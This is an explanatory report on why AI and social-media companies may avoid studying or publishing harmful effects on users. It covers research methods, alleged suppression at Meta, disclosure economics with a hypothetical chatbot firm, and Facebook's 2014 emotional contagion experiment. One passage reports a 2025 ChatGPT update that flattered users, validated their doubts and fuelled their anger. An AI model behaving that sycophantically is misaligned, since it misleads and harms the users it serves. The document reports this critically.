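# How reputational risk affects whether AI developers study and disclose effects on users

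## What companies can learn about their users, and what they risk by learning it

Companies that run social platforms and chatbots keep detailed records of what people do on them. They can also question users or test different versions of the product on them. This lets a company study its product's effects on users, meaning changes in mood, mental health, beliefs, relationships or dependence that the product causes or worsens. Internal research usually means studies that a company runs on its own users or data, published or not. It sometimes produces an adverse finding, a result suggesting that the product harms some users.

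Research on how a product affects its users can help a company fix the product. It also carries reputational risk, the expected loss of trust among users, staff, investors and lawmakers if the research becomes known. Facebook (now Meta) lost trust in 2014, after it published an experiment on users' emotions, and again in 2021, when a former employee leaked its studies of Instagram and teenagers. Chatbot developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since begun research on their own users and face the same decisions about what to study and publish.

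### Ways of studying users

The simplest method is to ask users. Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta until 2024, surveyed users of Facebook Marketplace, the site's section for buying and selling. He reported in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), that 9% of Marketplace users had at least one negative experience in the past month. A survey can show how common a problem is, but not what caused it. Repeating the survey with the same people helps somewhat. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues followed 439 chatbot users over time in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) and found that heavier engagement was associated with lower well-being, through less in-person contact with others. Even then, a divorce or job loss could have caused both the heavier use and the lower well-being.

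Usage logs and conversations record what people did, which is often different from what they remember doing. Developers now use software to sort conversations by topic or tone so that no employee needs to read them. But the logs don't cover what happens after the user closes the window. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, cautions that people who come to regret what they did may never return to tell the chatbot. Logs that contain a lot of distress also can't show whether the product caused it or attracted people who already felt it.

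An A/B test can show whether a change to a product causes a change in its users. The company gives two randomly chosen groups of live users different versions of the product, usually without their knowledge. Because the groups are chosen at random, any consistent difference between them must come from the version. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and well over 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. Most tests last two weeks or less and track clicks, return visits and other measures of use. For those measures, a short test usually leads to the same decision as a longer one. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. In one exception, Facebook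 gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters, and they were more active than everyone else after a month but less active after two years. All these results are about use, so a company that wanted to know whether its product affects loneliness would also have to ask its test groups about loneliness.

A randomised trial in the medical sense also assigns people by chance, but it recruits volunteers who know they are in a study and measures outcomes such as loneliness directly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran alongside a survey and a log analysis. In it, 981 people used different configurations of ChatGPT for 28 days. A trial like this can show, for example, whether a voice leaves people lonelier than text does. It gives much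 weaker evidence about the effect of heavy use, because participants choose how long to talk. Fang, Liu and colleagues warn in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) that high usage alone cannot explain how users fare.

In the last method, the deactivation study, randomly chosen users stop using a product for a time and researchers compare them with others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that they chose this method because observation cannot separate the effects of AI from differences that already existed, and trials that introduce people to AI can measure its effects only on beginners, who are becoming scarce. They paid 625 American users of ChatGPT to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one day, while a browser extension blocked the sites.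 Loneliness fell in the 14-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) relative to the one-day group, which is a small effect. Emotional state did not change significantly.

This result is tentative for several reasons. A fifth of the participants dropped out before the end, and more of them came from the one-day group. About one in five of those who finished in the 14-day group had broken the ban. Everyone who enrolled had agreed to quit for $40 a week, so the sample leaves out people who would not quit at that price, and they may be the most dependent. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue more generally that harms which build up over years are unlikely to reverse fully in a few weeks, and that a person who quits still lives among people who have not. If they are right, deactivation studies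 will tend to understate harm. Zhao and colleagues had also planned for an effect three times the size of the one they found, so their estimate is imprecise. A company could get a much more precise estimate by enrolling a hundred times as many users.

### Testing a model and studying its users

AI developers already do a great deal of safety research, but most of it tests models rather than studying users. To test a model, a developer sends it prompts and grades the replies, checking, for example, whether it gives a dangerous answer to someone who mentions suicide. To study users, a researcher has to find out whether people are worse off after months of talking to the model. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) makes the same distinction. Current evaluations can measure what a model does, but to establish this kind of harm, researchers must link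 the model's behaviour to a measurable change in people. A chatbot could pass every test of its individual answers and still, over many pleasant conversations, take the place of a user's friends.

Better model tests narrow the gap but don't close it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) presents a test, built from real conversations, for socially harmful behaviour by chatbots. The paper acknowledges that the test cannot capture patterns that develop over a long relationship, and says researchers need to follow real users over time to study attachment and dependence. An experiment on people must first tie a model's behaviour to a bad outcome, but developers can then test for that behaviour cheaply in every later model.

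In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and its checks failed to stop the release of a sycophantic version that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes those checks. OpenAI ran its standard test sets and safety tests, asked in-house experts to try the model, and ran an A/B test with a small number of users, tracking thumbs up and thumbs down, side-by-side preferences and usage. The model did well on the test sets and users liked it, but some of the experts thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. By its own account, it had no release test for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process.

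Developers' publications show the same tendency. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five AI companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, and only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. The share for universities was only 6%, which suggests that lack of data explains part of the gap in research, since only the companies hold the logs. The count also leaves out research that companies did not publish. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models, looking only at properties of the model and its production, such as bias, privacy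 and energy use. The reports contained little even on these topics, and developers said in interviews that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule.

Some of the reasons are practical. A developer can test a model without users before release, then retrain it and test again. A study of users takes months and asks about private matters, and the product may change before it ends. OpenAI had issued five major updates to that model in about a year. The results also differ for the company, because a failed test reveals a defect before release, while a study that finds users are worse off reveals harm already done to customers.

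### Where a study can stop

A study can stop at any of seven steps: choosing the question, approval, data collection, analysis, internal circulation, legal and communications review, and publication. Much of what the public knows about the early steps comes from Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former Meta researchers who testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025. Their accounts are allegations. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta responded to the charge that it deleted evidence by saying that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors.

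In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage said that a lawyer told her which research she could and could not do, and that she had instructions not to investigate what kinds of harm children were encountering in virtual reality.

Approval is the best documented step, because Facebook once published a description of it. In *Research review at Facebook*, Jackman (2016) explained that every proposal went to a research lead, who passed sensitive ones to a group of five with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. Work on those proposals began only when the whole group agreed that the benefits were clear and the possible downsides had been dealt with. Such a group protects users from careless experiments, but it can also reject a study because it fears what the study would find, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a refusal.

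A company can drop awkward questions when it collects data. Sattizahn alleges that Meta removed questions about psychological harm from his later research after his first surveys of headset users found it. A company can also choose how strict a standard to use when it analyzes the data. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers used a 10% threshold in a study reporting benefits to well-being. But research on possible harms to the 2020 US election used a stricter standard that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. Under that standard, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform no longer counted as significant. The correction is good practice, but it becomes a problem when researchers apply it only to harms.

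A finished study may then never be shared outside the team that wrote it. Sattizahn alleges that Meta restricted access to research it thought risky, so that researchers could hardly share it with colleagues elsewhere in the company. In 2020 Google began asking its scientists to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before studying certain sensitive topics, and in at least three cases it asked authors not to portray its technology negatively, Reuters reported in *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Six current and former Meta employees alleged that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed safety research after 2021, according to Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers* (2025). Scientists also need the company's permission to publish, and non-disclosure agreements generally bind those who might otherwise speak.

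In practice, these steps don't always happen in order, since a lawyer may be involved from the first one. Where a study stops still matters, because a court or a leaker may years later release a report that stalled in legal review, but there is almost nothing to find if nobody was allowed to ask the question.

### Three costs of an adverse finding

Google warned on one of the web pages Reuters saw that seemingly harmless projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Reputational, regulatory and legal issues each harm a company in different ways.

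A company suffers reputational loss when the people who deal with it trust it less. This loss is hard to measure because bad news usually also brings the prospect of fines and lawsuits. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) separates these effects using British enforcement cases from 2001 to 2011. Financial regulators kept investigations secret until they could announce the misconduct and the penalty together, and private lawsuits rarely followed, so any fall in the firm's market value beyond the penalty reflected lost reputation. On average, that loss was nearly nine times the fine. It appeared only when the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, and misconduct that hurt outsiders had no effect on the share price. An adverse finding about a company's users concerns its own customers, so it is the kind of news that damages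 reputation. The ninefold figure should not be applied to technology companies, however, because it comes from proven misconduct by financial and listed firms, and the losses were smaller for larger firms.

Legal liability often depends on what a company knew and when, and it can lead to very large damages, penalties or settlements. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

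New regulation governs future conduct across a whole industry, including companies that never studied their effects on users. After Sattizahn and Savage testified, Senator Chris Coons called on Congress to legislate (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). A company that publishes an adverse finding may therefore bring new rules on its competitors as well as itself, but it alone suffers the reputational loss.

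An invented case shows how one finding can set off all three. Finch runs a chatbot with 10 million users. It recruits 20,000 of them for a three-month trial and gives half of them a version that remembers earlier conversations. At the end, 12% of that half say they have nobody to confide in, compared with 10% of the others. By then Finch has given the memory feature to all its users, and a difference of two percentage points across 10 million users is 200,000 people. Finch's report on the trial is dated March, and the company leaves the feature on.

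In September a newspaper obtains the report. Finch's reputation suffers, parents cancel subscriptions and several engineers resign. The family of one user sues, and their lawyers get the report and its date through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. The report is evidence that Finch knew for six months. Then a senator cites the figure of 200,000 at a hearing and proposes limits on memory in every companion chatbot, including those of rivals that never ran a trial. Finch could have reduced its legal exposure by switching the feature off in March. It could have avoided all three consequences, at least for a time, by never running the trial, but the same 200,000 people would still have had nobody to confide in.

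## Why a company may prefer not to know

Economists have analysed choices like Finch's since the 1980s, usually by imagining a seller who knows something about a product that buyers don't. They first argued that hiding bad news is useless because buyers will infer it from the seller's silence. That argument depends on conditions that research on users rarely meets, and it also assumes that the seller already has the information.

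### Why silence can give bad news away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they can conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague, and even a monopolist states the true number.

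With many sellers, the same reasoning applies to each in turn, starting with the best. Economists call this unravelling, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, describes it. The best firm publishes first to set itself apart. The second-best firm is then the best of those still silent, so it publishes too, and so on until only the worst has said nothing. If every chatbot developer had measured how lonely its users became, and everyone knew they had, the developer with the least lonely users would publish first and the others would follow, even if no law required it.

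Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, got the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold but not misreport any of them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

For this to work, outsiders must know that the company has the information and be able to check whatever it publishes. Publishing must cost the company nothing, apart from any effect the news has on what buyers will pay. Buyers must also assume the worst when a company publishes nothing. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions, including that quality varies along a single scale and that buyers all want the same thing.

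Research on users fails to meet most of these conditions. Anyone can count apples, but outsiders cannot easily check a claim that a product will "make the buyer happy", to use Grossman's example. Grossman showed that a warranty can replace a checkable claim if buyers can later observe some event, such as a car breaking down, that happens more often with bad products. A chatbot developer could hardly offer a warranty that users won't become lonely, because the developer and the user would be unlikely to agree on what had caused the loneliness.

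Publishing also has a cost. In Grossman's model, disclosing bad news lowers the seller's price, but silence would lower it just as much. Publishing an adverse finding about users can bring lawsuits and new rules as well, which a silent company may escape. Dranove and Jin explain that when disclosure has a cost of its own, only sellers above a certain quality disclose. They suggest that hospitals behave this way, since highly ranked ones often advertise their rankings while average ones stay silent.

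Buyers also do not always assume the worst when a company discloses nothing. Restaurants have not usually displayed their hygiene reports until regulators required it, which would make little sense if diners assumed that every restaurant without a posted report was filthy. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that if even a small share of buyers assume every product is safe, firms earn higher profits and have less incentive to disclose.

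### When outsiders cannot tell whether a study exists

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but outsiders seldom know what an AI company has studied. Milgrom acknowledged that the full-disclosure result in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but chatbot users cannot verify such a statement from a company.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the assumption that investors know whether a manager has information about the firm. In its model, managers who have information can prove what it is, but those who have none cannot prove that. Investors therefore value a silent firm somewhere between the worst case and the average. Managers disclose news that would raise the firm's value above that level and withhold worse news, because investors may think they have nothing to report.

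A hypothetical example shows how much a company can hide in this way. Suppose that 100 companies have scores for how well their users fare, spread evenly from 0 to 100. Fifty have run a study and know their score, but outsiders don't know which fifty. If outsiders value every silent company at 41, the companies that know they score above 41 will publish. The roughly 21 that know they score lower will stay silent, so even a company with a score of 5 will be valued at 41. These low scorers average about 21, and the 50 companies without a study, which are also silent, average 50. Together, the 71 silent companies average about 41, so the outsiders' guess is correct on average and nobody has a reason to act differently.

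If 90 of the 100 companies had run studies, the cutoff would be 24 by the same calculation. If all of them had, it would be zero, which is Grossman's result. So anything that tells outsiders which studies exist, even without the findings, makes it harder for companies to withhold unfavorable ones.

In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) considered what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. Investors then think less of a silent firm, so a manager with only moderately bad news can gain by publishing it, which reveals that the firm had been withholding information. Similarly, a company accused of harming its users may release a fairly reassuring study it had withheld.

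A company with many studies can also choose which ones to disclose. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has many pieces of data, but the buyer has time to take in only a few, so the salesman reports the most favourable. The buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but never learns how bad they are.

### Deciding whether to run the study

In Dye's model, chance determines who has information, but real companies decide whether to run a study, and disclosure rules affect that decision. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that, paradoxically, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if the law makes disclosure compulsory.

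Even when testing is free, a seller may choose not to test if the law requires it to disclose every result. Buyers infer from its silence that it has not tested and treat the product as average, which the seller may prefer to the risk of a bad result. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose everything it found. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested the product and is hiding the result, so the seller may as well test and publish.

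In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that each sell a different product and don't know how harmful it is. A firm can pay to find out, and the price varies from firm to firm. Consumers know how harmful products are in general, but not whether a particular firm has tested its own. Polinsky and Shavell initially assume that nobody compensates consumers for harm.

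In this model, more firms test when disclosure is voluntary than when it is compulsory. This is partly because a firm with a bad result can keep quiet and charge the same price as firms that never tested. Firms that never tested also do worse under voluntary disclosure, because consumers suspect them of hiding a bad result. When disclosure is compulsory, firms must reveal bad results, so consumers no longer suspect firms that have not tested.

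Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives consumers every test result. More firms test when disclosure is voluntary, so consumers get more good results, but they don't get the bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better. They expect firms to test too little under compulsory disclosure, because a firm usually captures only part of the information's value to society. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the firm captures exactly half.

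Polinsky and Shavell also asked whether liability changes their conclusions. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care. Firms in the model take just enough care to avoid paying, so consumers still bear the harm and the conclusions hold. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Consumers can then ignore the risk, so compulsory disclosure makes no difference. The firm still has a reason to test, to learn what the harm will cost it. Users who become lonely or dependent can rarely expect full compensation, so the negligence result probably fits chatbots better.

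The model omits one of the main reasons to study users, which is to make the product safer. Its firms decide how much care to take before they learn how harmful the product is. Polinsky and Shavell do consider customers who protect themselves once they know the risk, as when a patient takes a drug only with meals. This gives firms another reason to test and disclose, but they would still hide results that were bad enough.

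Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers should have to disclose, because sellers who can stay silent have too much reason to acquire information, including some that has no use beyond the sale. But according to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, this kind of result holds only if sellers and buyers are equally informed before the seller investigates. When the seller already knows more, compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes more efficient. Chatbot developers are usually in that position. They may see signs of a problem in their logs before anyone proposes a study, and a developer that expects bad news has the most to fear from a duty to publish it.

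A duty to disclose also needs enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes discover a hidden result by compelling people to testify under oath. But heavier penalties for hiding results can reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages for concealing an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught rise, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset that the seller has said nothing about.

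### A worked example

A single formula can combine the decision to study with the decision to publish:

Value of studying = (1 − p)G + p[F − min(B, qL)] − c

The value of not studying is 0. A study costs c. With probability 1 − p it finds nothing wrong, and the company gains G from the good result. With probability p it produces an adverse finding. The company then gains F from fixing the product, but must either publish the finding and lose B or hide it. A hidden finding gets out with probability q, perhaps through a leak or a lawsuit, and the company then loses L. The average loss from hiding is therefore qL. The company picks the option with the smaller loss, so it loses min(B, qL) on average.

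Suppose Finch is deciding whether to run its trial. The numbers are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars. The trial costs 0.3 (c) and has a 30% chance of producing an adverse finding (p = 0.3). A good result is worth 2 (G), and fixing the product is worth 5 (F). Publishing an adverse finding costs 10 (B). A hidden finding has a 20% chance of leaking (q = 0.2), which would cost 40 (L).

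Hiding an adverse finding costs 0.2 × 40 = 8 on average, less than the 10 it costs to publish it. The value of studying is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (5 − 8) − 0.3 = 0.2, so Finch runs the trial. If the finding is adverse, Finch fixes the product but doesn't publish the finding.

Now suppose courts begin to award larger damages against companies that hid what they knew, raising L to 60. Hiding now costs 12, so Finch would rather publish. But the value of studying is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (5 − 10) − 0.3 = −0.4, so Finch does not run the trial. The larger damages stop the research, so nothing is disclosed and users lose the fix. More frequent leaks could have the same effect, because they also raise qL. So could a perfectly enforced duty to publish, as in the models of compulsory disclosure.

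A penalty of 1 for not studying would change the decision. It could be a fine for breaching a legal duty to study a product's effects. With L still at 60, Finch would lose 0.4 if it studied and 1 if it did not, so it would run the trial and publish whatever it found. Halving the cost of publishing to 5 would also lead Finch to study, because studying would then be worth 1.1. A safe harbour might achieve that by reducing penalties for companies that report in a specified way.

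If L is only 40, however, the penalty for not studying has no effect. Finch would have run the trial anyway, and it still hides an adverse finding because hiding costs 8 and publishing costs 10. A company can therefore obey a duty to study without the public learning anything. Cutting the cost of publishing to 5 works whether L is 40 or 60. The table gives the value of each option.

| Situation | Study, hide bad news | Study, publish bad news | Do not study | Finch's choice |
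|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 40 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | Studies and hides |
| L = 60 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0 | Does not study |
| L = 60, penalty of 1 for not studying | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | Studies and publishes |
| L = 60, B = 5 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 0 | Studies and publishes |
| L = 40, penalty of 1 for not studying | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 | Studies and hides |
| L = 40, B = 5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0 | Studies and publishes |
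| L = 40, enforced duty to publish | Not possible | −0.4 | 0 | Does not study |

With the original numbers, raising L alone would never lead Finch to publish an adverse finding, because Finch stops studying once L passes about 43, and publishing becomes better for Finch than hiding only when L passes 50. This result depends on the numbers chosen. If fixing the product were worth 7 instead of 5, Finch would study and publish with L at 60, even without a penalty for not studying.

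The formula also assumes that nobody thinks worse of Finch for having no study. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, consumers do think worse of a silent firm when disclosure is voluntary. If users came to expect this research and distrusted developers that published none, that distrust would act as a penalty for silence. Finch could avoid the penalty only by publishing, so unlike a fine for not studying, it would also discourage Finch from hiding results.

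A legal duty to study also requires someone to specify the study, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that regulators know too little to do this well. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Dranove and Jin add that when sellers must disclose one aspect of quality, they may improve it and neglect others. A developer that had to report on users' loneliness might pay less attention to their dependence.

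### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats Finch as a single person, but its staff have their own motives. A researcher may want to publish to advance their career or because they think it is right, while a manager may want to protect a launch. The manager may give little weight to L because they may have left by the time a hidden finding gets out. Staff also affect q, since the people who wrote a buried report are among those most able to leak it. A company can lower q by letting fewer people read the report, as Sattizahn alleges Meta did.

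Competition can also discourage disclosure. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, found that two firms with different products and a cost of disclosure would disclose less as competitors than as a cartel. Some findings damage a whole industry. Dranove and Jin note that all cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others, because the news would reduce demand for all of them. A developer whose chatbot is safer than most may have the same reason to keep quiet about harms that chatbots have in common.

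A single number for the harm publishing does to a company also hides differences between audiences. The same report might reassure researchers, alarm parents and give evidence to a lawyer who is suing the company. Even publishing good news can harm the company later. Dranove and Jin describe sellers who hold back a good result because they fear having to disclose the next one, which may be worse. G is smaller than it looks for a developer with the same fear.

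Finally, the formula assumes that a study is clearly good or bad news, but people can dispute most findings about users. Finch could call a difference of two percentage points too small to matter, and a critic could reply that it amounts to 200,000 people. The company also designs the study, so it has some control over p. A short trial with few participants is less likely to detect harm than a long one with many. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that when sellers choose what information a test will provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. Users learn from a pass that a product met a standard, but not by how much.

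*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to competing firms, which use it in their own businesses. The companies choose how much to spend on safety, but not whether to study harm or publish what they find. The main model also assumes that accidents damage the reputations of these firms but not the developer's. The developer may then spend too little on safety, because it does not receive the full benefit. Similarly, F may be small for a developer whose model runs inside another company's companion app, because the app's owner would keep part of the gain from any fix. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public under its own name, so it keeps more of that gain but also bears the reputational loss itself.

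## The backlash against Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

In June 2014 Facebook published a fairly reassuring result and lost trust because people objected to how the company had obtained it. The formula for Finch doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a company gains by publishing a good result.

Emotional contagion is the spread of moods from one person to another. Psychologists had seen it in laboratories, but some suspected that reading about friends' happiness on social media made users feel worse about their own lives. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested both ideas on Facebook's users. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University at the time of the experiment.

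### How the experiment worked

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its ranked selection of friends' posts, for 689,003 people who used the site in English. Software labeled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. One group of users saw fewer positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the type being reduced had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. Omitted posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could appear the next time the user loaded the feed. Facebook did not alter private messages.

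Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The control groups had to differ because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% contained a negative one. Someone who lost a tenth of the positive posts in their feed had to be compared with someone who lost 4.68% of all posts at random.

The software also counted the emotional words in users' own posts that week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something. The table gives the change in the share of emotional words compared with the control group, in percentage points. The figure d is the same change in standard deviations.

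| Facebook withheld | Positive words users wrote | Negative words users wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | −0.1 (d = 0.02) | +0.04 (d = 0.001) |
| Some negative posts | +0.06 (d = 0.008) | −0.07 (d = 0.02) |

The value of 0.001 is probably a misprint, because the test statistic printed beside it implies a d of about 0.01. Even the largest of these effects is only a fifth the size of the small fall in loneliness among people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

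### What such a small effect means

Users who posted wrote about 200 words each that week. Those who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word per 1,000, or one every five weeks for an average user at that rate. The experiment had more effect on how much people wrote. They wrote 3.3% less, or six to seven fewer words a week, when Facebook withheld positive posts, and 0.3% less when it withheld negative ones. That result matters commercially to Facebook because it depends on its users to post.

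A small average change can include larger changes in a few people. An average fall of 0.1 percentage points could mean that every user changed by that much, or that one user in a hundred changed by ten points and the rest didn't change. Kramer and colleagues reported only group averages, so nobody can tell from their paper whether the week-long experiment harmed users who were already depressed.

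"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" argued that small effects matter on a site as large as Facebook, where an effect size of d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. But Facebook had roughly a billion users, so this total need not mean that anyone felt noticeably worse.

The experiment is good evidence that the feed slightly changes what people write, but weaker evidence that it changes how they feel. Kramer and colleagues defended the method by citing earlier work in which the software's counts correlated with people's own reports of well-being and with physiological measures. That doesn't show that a tiny shift in word use comes from a shift in feeling. The software would have counted "not happy" as positive, and a user might hold back a joke because the feed looked sombre, without feeling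 any sadder. Kramer and colleagues rejected simple copying as an explanation because withholding negative posts also led people to write more positive words. But people who adjust to the tone around them would do the same. Asking a sample of users how they felt would have given Facebook more direct evidence.

People who saw fewer happy posts from friends wrote slightly less cheerful posts. This was mildly good news for Facebook, because it was evidence against the idea that seeing friends' happiness makes users miserable.

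### Consent and ethical review

The paper appeared online on 2 June 2014, and by the end of the month American and British newspapers were covering the outcry against it. Critics asked why Facebook had not sought users' consent and why no ethics board had reviewed the experiment.

Kramer and colleagues had written that every user agrees to Facebook's Data Use Policy on joining, and that this constituted informed consent. Researchers normally use the term to mean that people learn about a particular study and can refuse to take part. Facebook's users had no such chance, and even afterwards they could not find out whether Facebook had altered their own feeds.

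Whether the experiment needed ethical review depended on who had run it. American universities have institutional review boards, which check research on people against a federal policy known as the Common Rule. Cornell's board did not review the experiment, which involved 689,003 users. It decided that the project did not fall under its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes, and the university confirmed this after the outcry. Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. Yet the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, including two who were then at Cornell.

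The paper had appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, whose editor-in-chief, Verma, responded in July with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. An expression of concern alerts readers to a problem without withdrawing the paper. Verma defended the decision to publish because the Common Rule did not prevent the authors from using data that Facebook had collected. But he called it a matter of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out. *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* (2014), an editorial in another journal, describes similar questions that journal's editors had already faced about studies of online forums and YouTube videos.

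Kramer and Facebook both apologised within days of the first wave of coverage. A *Los Angeles Times* column on Facebook's statement carried the headline "another non-apology apology". In a *Guardian* reader poll, 84% of respondents said they had lost trust in Facebook, and 66% said they were considering closing their accounts. The respondents chose to answer a poll about a scandal, so the figures can't be applied to Facebook's users in general, and those who considered closing their accounts may not have done so.

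Eleven years after Facebook's study was published, *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments* (2025) still uses it as its example of research without informed consent. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* makes the stronger charge that Facebook manipulated and harmed the participants. Manipulation is a fair description of what Facebook did to the feed, but the measured effects give little support to the claim of harm.

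### What people objected to

Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, read 2,790 reader comments on 20 news articles about the experiment. They chose comments because people who dislike research rarely volunteer for surveys about it, and because people who don't use Facebook also comment. They sorted the reactions into four themes but did not report how many comments belonged to each.

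Some commenters had not known that Facebook ran experiments, and they objected to the whole practice. "At least lab rats get paid in chow," one wrote. These commenters rarely considered whether the research might benefit anyone, although ethics boards usually weigh benefits against harms.

Others feared manipulation. Many had apparently not realised that Facebook selects what appears in the feed, and this upset them as well as the experiment. Some worried about missing a friend's good news or call for help, and others asked what would have happened to a user close to suicide. People commented far more on the group that saw a gloomier feed than on the others, though Facebook had withheld cheerful posts from that group, not added sad ones.

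The remaining commenters were not surprised. Some, including many who did not use Facebook, took the study as proof of what they already thought of the company and blamed users for trusting it. The rest saw nothing wrong, and several explained that software companies run A/B tests all the time.

Hallinan and colleagues concluded that no single change would have satisfied everyone, because people disagreed about what Facebook was and what it owed them. But they thought that asking users to opt in, or at least letting them opt out, would have addressed some of the main complaints. Their sample leans towards people with strong opinions, so it shows the range of objections better than it shows how common each one was.

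### What Facebook changed

Facebook set up an internal review process for research, which Hallinan and colleagues give as an example of how controversy can lead to change. They cite Jackman and Kanerva's account, *Evolving the IRB* (institutional review board), from 2016. Under this process, an experiment on users' emotions would presumably have counted as sensitive and gone to a group of five reviewers at Facebook, any one of whom could have stopped it.

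Facebook's review process addressed the complaint that nobody had checked the experiment. It did less for people who wanted Facebook to ask them first, because approval from five reviewers is not consent from users. The process also applied to research, so if Facebook had changed everyone's feed without measuring the effect, there would have been no research proposal to review, even though many more people would have been exposed to the change. Reviewing studies more strictly than product launches makes it easier for a company to launch a feature than to study its effects.

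### Whether experiments went out of sight

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, defended the experiment and urged scientists to run more like it. In 2014 she and several colleagues published "Misjudgements will drive social trials underground" in *Nature*. They worried that companies would learn to keep their experiments secret.

Facebook ran the experiment in January 2012 and faced no public criticism for it until June 2014, when the paper came out. It could have avoided the backlash by keeping the result for its own use, so other companies might conclude that it is safer not to publish such research.

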